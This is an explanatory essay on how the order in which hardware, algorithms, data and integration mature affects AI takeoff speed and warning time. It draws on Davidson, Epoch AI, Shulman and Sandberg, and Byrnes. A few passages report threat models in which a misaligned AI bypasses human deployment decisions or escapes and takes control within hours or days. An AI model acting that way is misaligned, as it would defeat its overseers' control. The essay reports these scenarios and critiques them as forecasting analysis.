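# How the last missing ingredient affects warning time before transformative AI

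## Ingredients, overhang and warning time: the terms and the basic arithmetic

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It needs computing hardware, algorithms (the methods by which a computer learns and reasons), data to learn from, and the integration of these into working systems that people use. These four ingredients improve at different speeds and for different reasons, so they will probably not all become good enough in the same year. Which one comes last affects how much of the others has accumulated by then, how abruptly AI's abilities grow, and how much notice governments, companies and the public get.

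The electric car has the same history. For most of the twentieth century, carmakers had good electric motors, tyres, brakes and roads, and most homes in rich countries had mains electricity. But carmakers lacked a battery that could store enough energy at a tolerable weight and price. Once lithium-ion cells became cheap enough, they didn't have to invent the rest of the car. The battery was the last ingredient, meaning the last necessary input to become sufficient.

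### The latest-date model

The simplest model gives each ingredient a date on which it becomes good enough. Transformative AI arrives on the latest of the four:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{algorithms}},\ T_{\text{data}},\ T_{\text{integration}})$$

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used the same rule with other ingredients to simulate when software copies of human brains might become possible. Under this rule, speeding up any ingredient other than the last adds to the surplus but does not change the arrival date.

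Suppose that hardware suffices in 2030, data in 2033 and the algorithm in 2041, and that integration adds no further delay. Transformative AI then arrives in 2041, with the algorithm as the last ingredient. Chips keep getting cheaper in the meantime. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, then over the eleven years from 2030 to 2041 it grows by a factor of

$$1.4^{11} \approx 40$$

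A budget that could have paid for one running copy of the system in 2030, if anyone had known the algorithm, pays for about 40 copies in 2041. The number of copies it can pay for grows by a factor of about 2.7 during the three-year wait for data, and by a further factor of about 15 during the eight years after that until the algorithm arrives.

The surplus is sensitive to the growth rate because growth compounds. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a summary of work for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.32-fold a year. At that rate, the same eleven years leave a surplus of about 21-fold, roughly half the earlier figure. If hardware is itself the last ingredient, the exponent is zero and the factor is 1, so the budget pays for only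 one copy.

Fixed thresholds are a simplification because ingredients can partly replace each other. Better hardware lets a developer get by with worse software, and vice versa, as Miller pointed out in *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008).

### Kinds of overhang

An overhang is the surplus of the other inputs that has built up by the time the last ingredient arrives. The example above produces a hardware overhang, because there is more computing power than the first capable system needs, so people can run many copies at once, or faster ones. This matters because, according to *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the research group AI Impacts, if people can divert existing hardware to AI, a large number of powerful systems will probably exist soon after the first.

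*Why we need friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes an extreme version, in which AI copies quickly outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster than people. The worked example is far from that. Falling prices alone, at 1.4-fold a year, would take about 21 years after hardware first suffices to produce a thousandfold surplus, and about 41 years to produce a millionfold one.

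Writers use the term loosely. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an informal poll in which the author's friends gave different definitions of "hardware overhang". The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this concept useless, which seems right, because whether a given stock of chips is enough depends on how good the algorithms are. A claim about hardware is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a level of algorithmic progress. The post also distinguishes the world's total supply of chips from the amount that one laboratory could use if it wanted to, and says the second matters more for forecasts. The 40-fold figure measures how much further a fixed budget goes, rather than either of these amounts.

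Training a system, the long computation in which it learns, can take far more computing power than running a single copy afterwards. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* points out that a developer with barely enough chips to train a system may therefore have plenty to run it, because the chips become free once training ends. The worked example treats the two requirements as one threshold, but in practice hardware could be the last ingredient needed for training and still leave a surplus for running.

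Two other kinds of overhang don't involve chips. A content overhang is knowledge that people have already recorded and that a new system could absorb quickly. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raises this possibility. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, gives the example of a smart AI that becomes much better by quickly reading the whole internet. A capability overhang is a set of abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out or put to use. For example, a model might be able to do most of an accountant's work, but no firm has given it access to the accounts.

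### Jumps, fast growth and the two takeoffs

A large overhang makes a sudden change possible, but "sudden" can mean two things. One is a discontinuity, a jump in a measure of progress well above its past trend. People who study these jumps measure their size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best score on a test has risen by 5 points a year and a new system beats the record by 50 points, the jump equals ten years of progress.

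The other is growth that is merely very steep. Davidson compares a system that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy with one that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training the second takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer who buys twice as many chips and finds an algorithm that needs half the computing power has four times the effective compute.

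Davidson expected the effective compute in training runs to rise more than fivefold a year over this stretch, and thought it could rise a hundredfold a year. Developers would cover the factor of 10,000 in a little under six years at fivefold growth and in two years at hundredfold growth. Progress would be smooth in both cases, though the two-year version may feel like a jump to people who must pass a law or retrain a workforce. Assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 50% chance that moving from the first level to the second would take less than three years, and about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten, but warned that these probabilities were not robust.

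AI systems that do AI research could account for part of this speed. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* models this feedback and finds that systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months. Such an explosion could also enlarge the hardware overhang without any new chips, because each improvement that reduces the compute a system needs lets the same chips run more copies.

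Writers on AI call the period of rapid growth around the transformative level a takeoff. Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities grow near that level, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. Davidson guessed that capability takeoff would last about three years, and that people would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. That guess assumes that the systems do what their developers intend. If they do not, Davidson expected impact to grow faster than capability, because AI systems acting against human wishes could at some point bypass the human decisions that had been limiting deployment.

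Transformative AI is defined by its impact. A system that could do most of the world's office work does not change the economy if its developer never releases or uses it, so integration counts as a separate ingredient.

### Warning time

Warning time is the time between a sign that a given observer could recognise and the arrival of transformative AI. Anyone who claims that the world will have "five years' notice" therefore has to say what the sign is, who can see it, and how long before the arrival it appears.

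Warning time for the same event can differ widely between observers. Suppose the arrival in the worked example comes in December 2041. In January 2040, researchers at one company find that a new algorithm works in a small trial, and the company keeps the result secret. In September 2041 it releases a product, and outsiders first see what the system can do. The researchers have 23 months of warning and the public has three. A government that tests the company's systems before release would have an amount in between, depending on when the company hands them over and whether the testers understand what they are looking at.

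The other dates in the example give little warning. Hardware became sufficient in 2030, but nobody could have known that at the time, because the computing power the system needs depends on an algorithm that did not yet exist. Chip prices were public, but they were a useful sign only to someone who already knew how far they had to fall.

### The origin of the question in writing on brain emulation

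The reasoning goes back at least to the 1990s, when it was applied to whole brain emulation, a hypothetical process in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and build a software model that behaves like the original. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) supposed that computers might match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence. Engineers could then copy the brain's software without understanding it, much as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine.

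Hanson used this to argue against delaying emulation by political means. A delayed transition "might be more sudden, since supporting technologies should be more mature". Computers would keep improving during the delay, so the first emulations would be cheaper to copy and run faster.

In a footnote, Hanson gave an example in which delay has the opposite effect. Machines that assemble products atom by atom would probably arrive less suddenly if they came later, because ordinary manufacturing would be less far behind them by then. Better factories would already do part of these machines' job, whereas better computers are an input to emulation and make its arrival a bigger event. Both effects apply to AI to some degree, since cheaper chips add to the surplus available to the final system and also improve the weaker systems that people use before it.

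In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) explicitly asked how the order in which technologies arrive affects how much warning society gets. Emulation requires scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a software model, and simulating that model on a computer. If these capabilities develop fairly independently, they are unlikely to all mature at the same time. If computing power comes last, researchers can emulate simple animals first and more complex ones as computers improve, which gives society time to adapt to the prospect of human emulations.

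Now suppose that the last piece is scan resolution, scan interpretation or neuron modelling. Big enough computers already exist when that piece is solved, so even a small project can move quickly from emulating simple organisms to emulating complex ones. Sandberg and Bostrom called this a surprise scenario, in which society has little time to consider that human emulation is possible.

According to their roadmap, extra funding can fairly easily buy more computers or scanning machines, but it does less to fill gaps in the understanding of neuroscience. When the missing piece is something that money can buy, governments and investors have more control over the date.

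Bostrom's *Superintelligence* repeated the point that the order of these technologies affects how much warning people get, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier set of notes from the same reading group. Like Shulman and Sandberg in 2010, Bostrom also applied similar reasoning to AI, where progress could become very easy if researchers found one last key insight when much else was ready.

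The reasoning may not carry over to AI that people build step by step. One participant in the reading group said that technology almost always advances fairly smoothly, and that emulation looks like an unusual exception because its makers would be copying a finished design from nature instead of working out their own. Such copying resembles picking a lock, where a thief's growing skill gains him nothing until the lock opens, and then gains him everything behind the door. People who build AI step by step benefit from most of the steps, so the participant found it odd that writers so often predict an abrupt jump there too, and for entirely different reasons.

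## If hardware comes last: a visible approach and little spare computing power

Suppose researchers have the algorithms and data for transformative AI, firms are ready to use it, and the only remaining step is to train a bigger system on more chips. Hardware is then the last ingredient, and outsiders have a good chance of seeing the change coming.

Developers build weaker systems first, because a developer who can't yet afford the full system can afford one a tenth the size. People can then watch what each system does before anyone builds the next. Each larger system also takes chips, electricity and money in amounts that are hard to hide. Since the developer starts training as soon as it can pay for enough chips, the first capable system uses nearly all the hardware its builder can afford, leaving too few spare chips for a much larger successor.

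Outsiders already do this kind of counting. Epoch AI tracks the size of the largest AI data centres over time in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months.

Computing power is harder to estimate by company than by building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, based on the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed. The 90% range for Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's chips with other divisions, is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Estimates this rough would reveal a tenfold build-up, but they can't reliably show which company is ahead.

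The clearest sign would be AI systems greatly expanding chip production themselves. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, imagine OpenAI selling its AI's labour to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-etching machines. It would then be obvious to the world that AI was transformative, waiting for new chip factories would delay the next step, and ASML and the Netherlands could influence what followed.

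### Davidson's model of the approach

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy uses a compute-centric model to estimate how long such an approach would last. Davidson assumed that, even with 2020 algorithms, some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AI able to do every cognitive task. Davidson's median guess for that amount was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. In the model, better algorithms reduce the requirement, but no new kind of algorithm is needed, so Davidson largely assumes that the missing ingredient is scale.

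The model then measures the time from the 20% system described earlier to the 100% system, weighting tasks by their economic value. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms would profit from reorganizing their work around the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson estimated that the 20% system could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson estimated, from weak evidence, that the two systems were a factor of 10,000 apart in effective compute. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which gives a factor of roughly 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and ability, among people and between people and chimpanzees, suggested only about 100. Davidson considered a factor as low as 10 or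 as high as 100 million plausible.

Next comes the speed. The effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Spending can rise quickly at first, because the builder of the largest run can take a bigger share of the world's chips. Davidson expected this to supply about one factor of ten. After that, effective compute would grow only about 2.5-fold a year, so the remaining factor of 1,000 would take most of the time. The crossing takes about eight years in this simple version. Davidson then added complications:

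| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Simulation with more bottlenecks, still no help from AI | 12 |
| The same simulation, with AI doing part of the research and other work | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The drop from 12 years to five comes from AI speeding up its own development. If AI does half the research tasks, human researchers can spend all their time on the other half and get twice as much done. AI workers could also greatly outnumber the people they replace, which might raise the gain to about eightfold. The tasks that humans still have to do prevent a larger gain.

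The drop from five to three has two causes. Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied the AI of 2023 could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which left a smaller typical distance. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

Three years is the middle of a wide range, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5. Davidson's personal estimates were wider still, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20, because the model ignores delays in using new systems and rules out abrupt jumps in ability. Davidson put the chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%. The model also leaves out the role of data.

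### How the forecast has aged

The 2023 simulations put full automation of cognitive tasks at around 2043, and the interactive version of the model gives about 2040. *Takeoff speeds update*, another forecaster's revision that accounts for the reasoning models o1 and R1, moved the date to around 2030 by changing two inputs. It raised the growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to about twelvefold, based on Epoch's data. It also added a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³². The revision acknowledges that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in evidence, and its scenarios run from 2026 to 2035.

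Faster growth also shortens the visible stretch. At twelvefold a year, developers cover a factor of 10,000 in

$$\frac{\log 10{,}000}{\log 12} \approx 3.7 \text{ years}$$

without any help from AI, less than half of the eight years in Davidson's simple version. A lower requirement works in the same direction. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations, the median crossing fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

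Spending may have the opposite effect. Davidson put AI investment in 2023 at tens of billions of dollars a year, and expected a surge once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. Investors would find it harder to increase that tenfold than the 2023 figure, so new spending may speed up the last stretch less than Davidson's model assumed.

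The revised growth rate also weakens the case for a visible approach, because much of the growth comes from better algorithms, which outsiders can't count as they can data centres. The twelvefold rise combines roughly a fourfold rise in physical computing power with a threefold rise in algorithmic efficiency, so algorithms account for about 44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show how much more computing power is needed. At twelvefold annual growth, a tenfold increase would take 11 months, and a 100-million-fold increase would take more than seven years. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that limited computing power may well not stop AI-driven software progress from accelerating. If so, chip counts would be an even worse guide to the time remaining.

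### Running copies on the training cluster

Even when hardware comes last, chips that were barely enough for training can run many copies afterwards. A standard approximation shows how many.

Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. Passing one token through the model takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND operations, while running the finished model costs about 2N for each token it reads or writes. If the training cluster switches to running the model for as long as training took, the number of tokens it can process is

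$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The same cluster can produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, which is about 5 million a second. If one AI worker needs 10 tokens a second, or seven to eight English words, the cluster can run about 500,000 workers at once, day and night. Davidson put the number of people working on software for the most advanced AI in the tens of thousands.

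This assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it. They often don't, because a chip generating text can spend much of its time fetching parameters from memory. If the cluster were only a fifth as efficient at running the model as at training it, the 500,000 workers would become 100,000. The two kinds of capacity can also grow at different rates. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

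The estimate also depends on the other inputs. A worker that reasons at length might need 100 tokens a second, which cuts the original figure to 50,000. Slower training also leaves fewer copies, because doing the same job over more time takes a smaller cluster. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. At nine months, the same 15 trillion tokens imply about 190,000 workers.

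Davidson's assumptions produce a far larger surplus. If training takes 10³⁶ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, both with 2020 algorithms, the computing power used in training could run one copy for 10²⁰ seconds. Spread over 100 days, that is enough for about 10 trillion copies, in line with the figure in Davidson's report. The difference comes from the assumed ratio of training computation to running computation, which nobody can know before the system exists.

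A surplus this large could also make transformative AI arrive sooner. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer short of chips for training might therefore train a smaller system and run it for longer on each problem. Davidson guesses that this could cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

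The builder will probably also own or rent computing power beyond the training cluster. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly equally between research and serving customers in 2025, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. So the first capable system need not use nearly all the hardware its builder can afford. If the final run used a fifth of the company's chips, the company could run 2.5 million of the workers in the example on all of its chips, but only if it stopped serving customers and doing other research.

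### Buying and renting chips that already exist

Money can also be in surplus. Investors may hold back because they doubt that a bigger system will be profitable, then change their minds after a striking trial result or a jump in revenue. The developer can then suddenly spend far more on chips that other companies have already installed, without waiting for a new factory.

According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, taking a larger share of the world's chips plays a central role in crossings of less than a year in Davidson's model. In 2023, Davidson thought that the largest training run could still grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold in this way, but that by 2030 it could grow only tenfold to a hundredfold.

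At the end of 2025, leading developers still had some room to expand by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the working chips, and that the five developers with the most chips together probably used less than half. OpenAI could therefore have increased its computing power at most seven- to tenfold by taking every AI chip in the world. That is about one of the four tenfold increases in Davidson's best guess, although a company could gain more by moving its own chips from other work into a single training run.

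Anthropic made a smaller move of this kind in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Epoch estimates Anthropic was using in December 2025. The buildings and power supply already existed, so watching for new construction would have given no advance notice.

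A much bigger deal would be hard to keep secret. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a developer who wanted most of it would have to bargain with companies that need chips themselves. Such a deal would also push up prices, a possibility raised in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

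The room for such deals will probably shrink. In an illustration by Epoch, the two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their growth depends on how fast manufacturers make new chips.

Greenblatt and Mallen suggest that a developer could also convert factories that make other chips. They estimate that AI accounts for only about 15% of the most advanced production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which leaves plenty of phone-chip capacity to convert. But an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised kind, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's advanced processor production but more than 90%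 of its high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A converted phone-chip line would therefore produce processors with little memory to go with them.

Even so, Greenblatt and Mallen doubt that the world will get a clear sign from AI systems expanding chip production. They think there is about a 60% chance that a leading developer will build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. This could happen through fast software progress or the purchase of existing chips, for example. One commenter on their post thought the figure too high, because AI has so far progressed by scaling up hardware, algorithms and spending together, and saw no reason for algorithms to advance faster than the rest at that particular level of capability. The 60% is Greenblatt and Mallen's judgement, and they said that they might well change it.

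### Limits on chips and power in 2025 and 2026

A developer who needs more chips than already exist has to wait for suppliers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that data centres' electricity demand grew by almost 20% in 2025. Yet the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its central projection for 2030 close to the previous year's projection, because shortages in energy and technology supply chains are holding back construction.

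Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer waits at each scale of investment. A newsletter, *The IEA Weighs in*, gives the IEA's waiting times for some of the equipment.

| What the developer needs | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, under $30 million | Almost none | Epoch AI |
| Tens of thousands of purchased chips | About 6 months | Epoch AI |
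| A new data centre | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Electrical transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An executive at the memory maker Micron called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip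 Components explorer* cites reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

Electricity is the other constraint. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, though that total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. Some American developers have turned to gas power on their own sites, but they face a wait for turbines because orders for turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6.

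Even so, the chip supply has kept growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next step must therefore wait longer with each step. If the 2025 trend had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would push that to about 2035. Determined developers can sometimes build faster. xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years.

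These waits make a sudden leap in hardware less likely. They also give outsiders time to prepare, since they can use orders for turbines and plans for new chip factories to estimate roughly how much computing power could exist years later. But algorithms keep improving while the hardware is on order. If they become three times as efficient each year, chips that start work two years late can do nine times as much as they could have done on the original date. Opening a whole site at once after such a delay could produce a noticeable jump, but builders usually open very large data centres one building at a time, which would spread the jump out.

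## If an idea comes last: the case for a sudden arrival, and the reply

Outsiders have much less to watch when the missing ingredient is an idea than when it is a data centre. No supplier orders or planning documents show how close a researcher is to an insight. If the last ingredient is an algorithm, there may already be plenty of chips, data and money by the time someone finds it.

### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

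*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by several prominent AI researchers. They expected computers to exceed the brain's processing power within several decades. They thought cheap processing power would then lead to the right software within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually objected to the second step, because having fast hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to program intelligence.

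Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog summary of the talk the two gave, explains why they shared some of this doubt. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Faster hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often produced bigger gains.

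They suspected that progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment before designing the next. So 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, although both groups put in 10,000 person-years. From there the argument runs as follows:

1. AI needs certain insights, and adding researchers barely speeds them up.
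2. Hardware keeps improving while researchers look for them.
3. An AI can do more with more hardware, because its owners can run it faster, make it bigger or run more copies.
4. If hardware is the last ingredient, the first human-level AI uses about as much computing power as its builders can afford. After that it can expand only as fast as hardware does.
5. If an insight is the last ingredient, the builders already have far more hardware than they need and can expand the system at once.

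Optimists about software should therefore expect an early and gradual arrival, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", where "singularity" means runaway growth in machine intelligence. Most people would also be unprepared for a late arrival, because after decades of disappointing results they would not expect it.

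Salamon (2011) made a similar argument about speed. A biological brain runs at a fixed rate, whereas software runs faster on faster hardware. If software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI might think far faster than people from the start.

### Whether a late arrival has to be sharp

The case for a sudden arrival requires the last idea to come late relative to hardware. If human-level AI needs far more computing power than expected, chips could still be scarce when it arrives, even in 2070, and the arrival would then be gradual.

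Slow growth in hardware would also make a late arrival less sudden. If the algorithm comes 20 years after hardware is good enough, the 1.4-fold annual growth in the earlier example leaves a hardware surplus of about 840-fold, but 1.1-fold growth leaves only about sevenfold. A late but fairly smooth arrival is therefore possible if AI is expensive to run or chips improve slowly.

A bigger problem is that spare hardware can only magnify a jump that something else has caused. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates this with a new audio player. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Millions of people can copy the player the day it comes out, but little changes, because their computers already run a slightly worse one. Similarly, a million copies of a human-level AI would change little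 if they replaced a million copies of something nearly as good. Shulman and Sandberg's argument requires the last insight to be a large improvement by itself, and growth in hardware doesn't establish that.

The first premise also suggests a limit on what happens after the arrival. If ten times as many human researchers would barely speed up the next insight, it's hard to see why ten times as many AI researchers would do much better. The copies could write software and run businesses, but they might wait a long time for the next big idea.

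Faster thinking speeds up the next insight more than extra copies do, but the wait for experiments limits the gain. Suppose reaching that insight takes humans six years of thought and four years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would need 0.6 years of thought and the same four years of waiting, or 4.6 years in total. At a thousand times human speed, it would still need slightly more than four years. So if the missing idea comes last, the sudden change might be in the work that many copies do, while further improvements in AI come more slowly.

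The evidence for the first premise is also out of date. In 2010, researchers had few methods that reliably turned more hardware into more ability. They have since found some, which is why Davidson could build a forecast around scale. The argument now applies only if those methods can't produce transformative AI without another insight.

### One missing insight on top of today's models

Bostrom's version, in which one last key insight arrives when much else is ready, relies less on chips. AI might then go from below human level to far above it with hardly any time in between. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

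$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the last insight makes further improvements a hundred times easier, the same team progresses a hundred times faster.

A discussion on LessWrong applied this reasoning to current AI by contrasting two worlds. In one, developers already have every technique they need. As they scale up, their models progress from intern level to junior developer, researcher and eventually research leader. The last of these steps might take only weeks or months, but each model would be somewhat better than the one before. Building them would also take a huge industrial effort, which governments could regulate.

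In the other world, at least one technique is missing, perhaps a way for a model to keep learning from experience after its release. Today's models already exceed people in breadth of knowledge, speed, and how much text they can process at once. When somebody adds the missing technique, the first general system will have all these strengths from its first day. Even a crude version could be the most capable mind on Earth. The writer who drew the contrast expected such a system to escape and take control within hours or days if it pursued goals that conflicted with human ones.

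The hours-or-days prediction requires much more than the contrast does. Great knowledge and speed don't guarantee that a crude first version can outwit the people running it, get enough computers, and avoid mistakes it has never had a chance to learn from.

People also use much of the surplus already. A lawyer who asks a model for relevant cases combines its knowledge with human judgement, so some of the benefit of a complete system comes early. AI Impacts uses this point against the idea that the first fully human-level system must bring a jump in the skills where machines are already ahead. But it makes an exception for abilities that people can't combine with their own. If a computer reacts quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its reaction speed. Similarly, a model that needs a person to check each step works at roughly that person's pace, and it could speed up all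 at once when the checking becomes unnecessary.

### Byrnes's brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects an even more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that researchers will eventually find it in a different learning algorithm that resembles the brain's.

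The main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It contains about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The whole brain's design fits in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people have used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

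That is good evidence that such an algorithm exists. It says less about how cheaply a computer could run it or how quickly researchers could perfect it, and on those questions Byrnes offers estimates:

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Wait for the new method | Probably 5–25 years from 2025 |
| Hardware to train or run one human-level system | About one gaming graphics chip |
| Research needed between the first impressive results and superintelligence | Perhaps 0–30 person-years |
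| Calendar time for that stretch | 0–2 years |
| Groups or people then able to train such a system | Tens of thousands |

The hardware estimate amounts to a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them at full speed would finish in

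$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 23 \text{ days}$$

The largest data centre of mid-2025 had 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to carry out 30,000 such training runs at once, at ten chips each. But a project that needs only ten chips does not need a large data centre, so nobody who counts data centres would notice it.

Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because of how the system would learn. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no clear way past what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the research would go into making the system useful at all. Once it could reach human level this way, a little more work and training would take it further. Researchers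 who got stuck could also look for tricks in the 100,000 or so papers that neuroscientists have written about the brain, which would be a content overhang for the developers.

None of this requires AI to improve itself. Since training would be so cheap, the developers would have little need for early revenue and little reason to release anything. The method would look like an obscure academic interest until at most two years before superintelligence.

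An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable idea by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but replies that an idea can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find. Byrnes cites the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. Byrnes also expects language models to remain everyday research tools comparable to code editors. If they can do more and help find the missing idea, when it arrives depends partly on computing power, and the idea and computing power are less separate than Byrnes assumes.

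### How long the last stretch would take

A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new kind of AI may be coming but disputes how suddenly it would arrive. The commenter argues that researchers would first have a weaker version, which they might combine with language models. This version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, so it would first become useful on a very large cluster. The commenter expects someone to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

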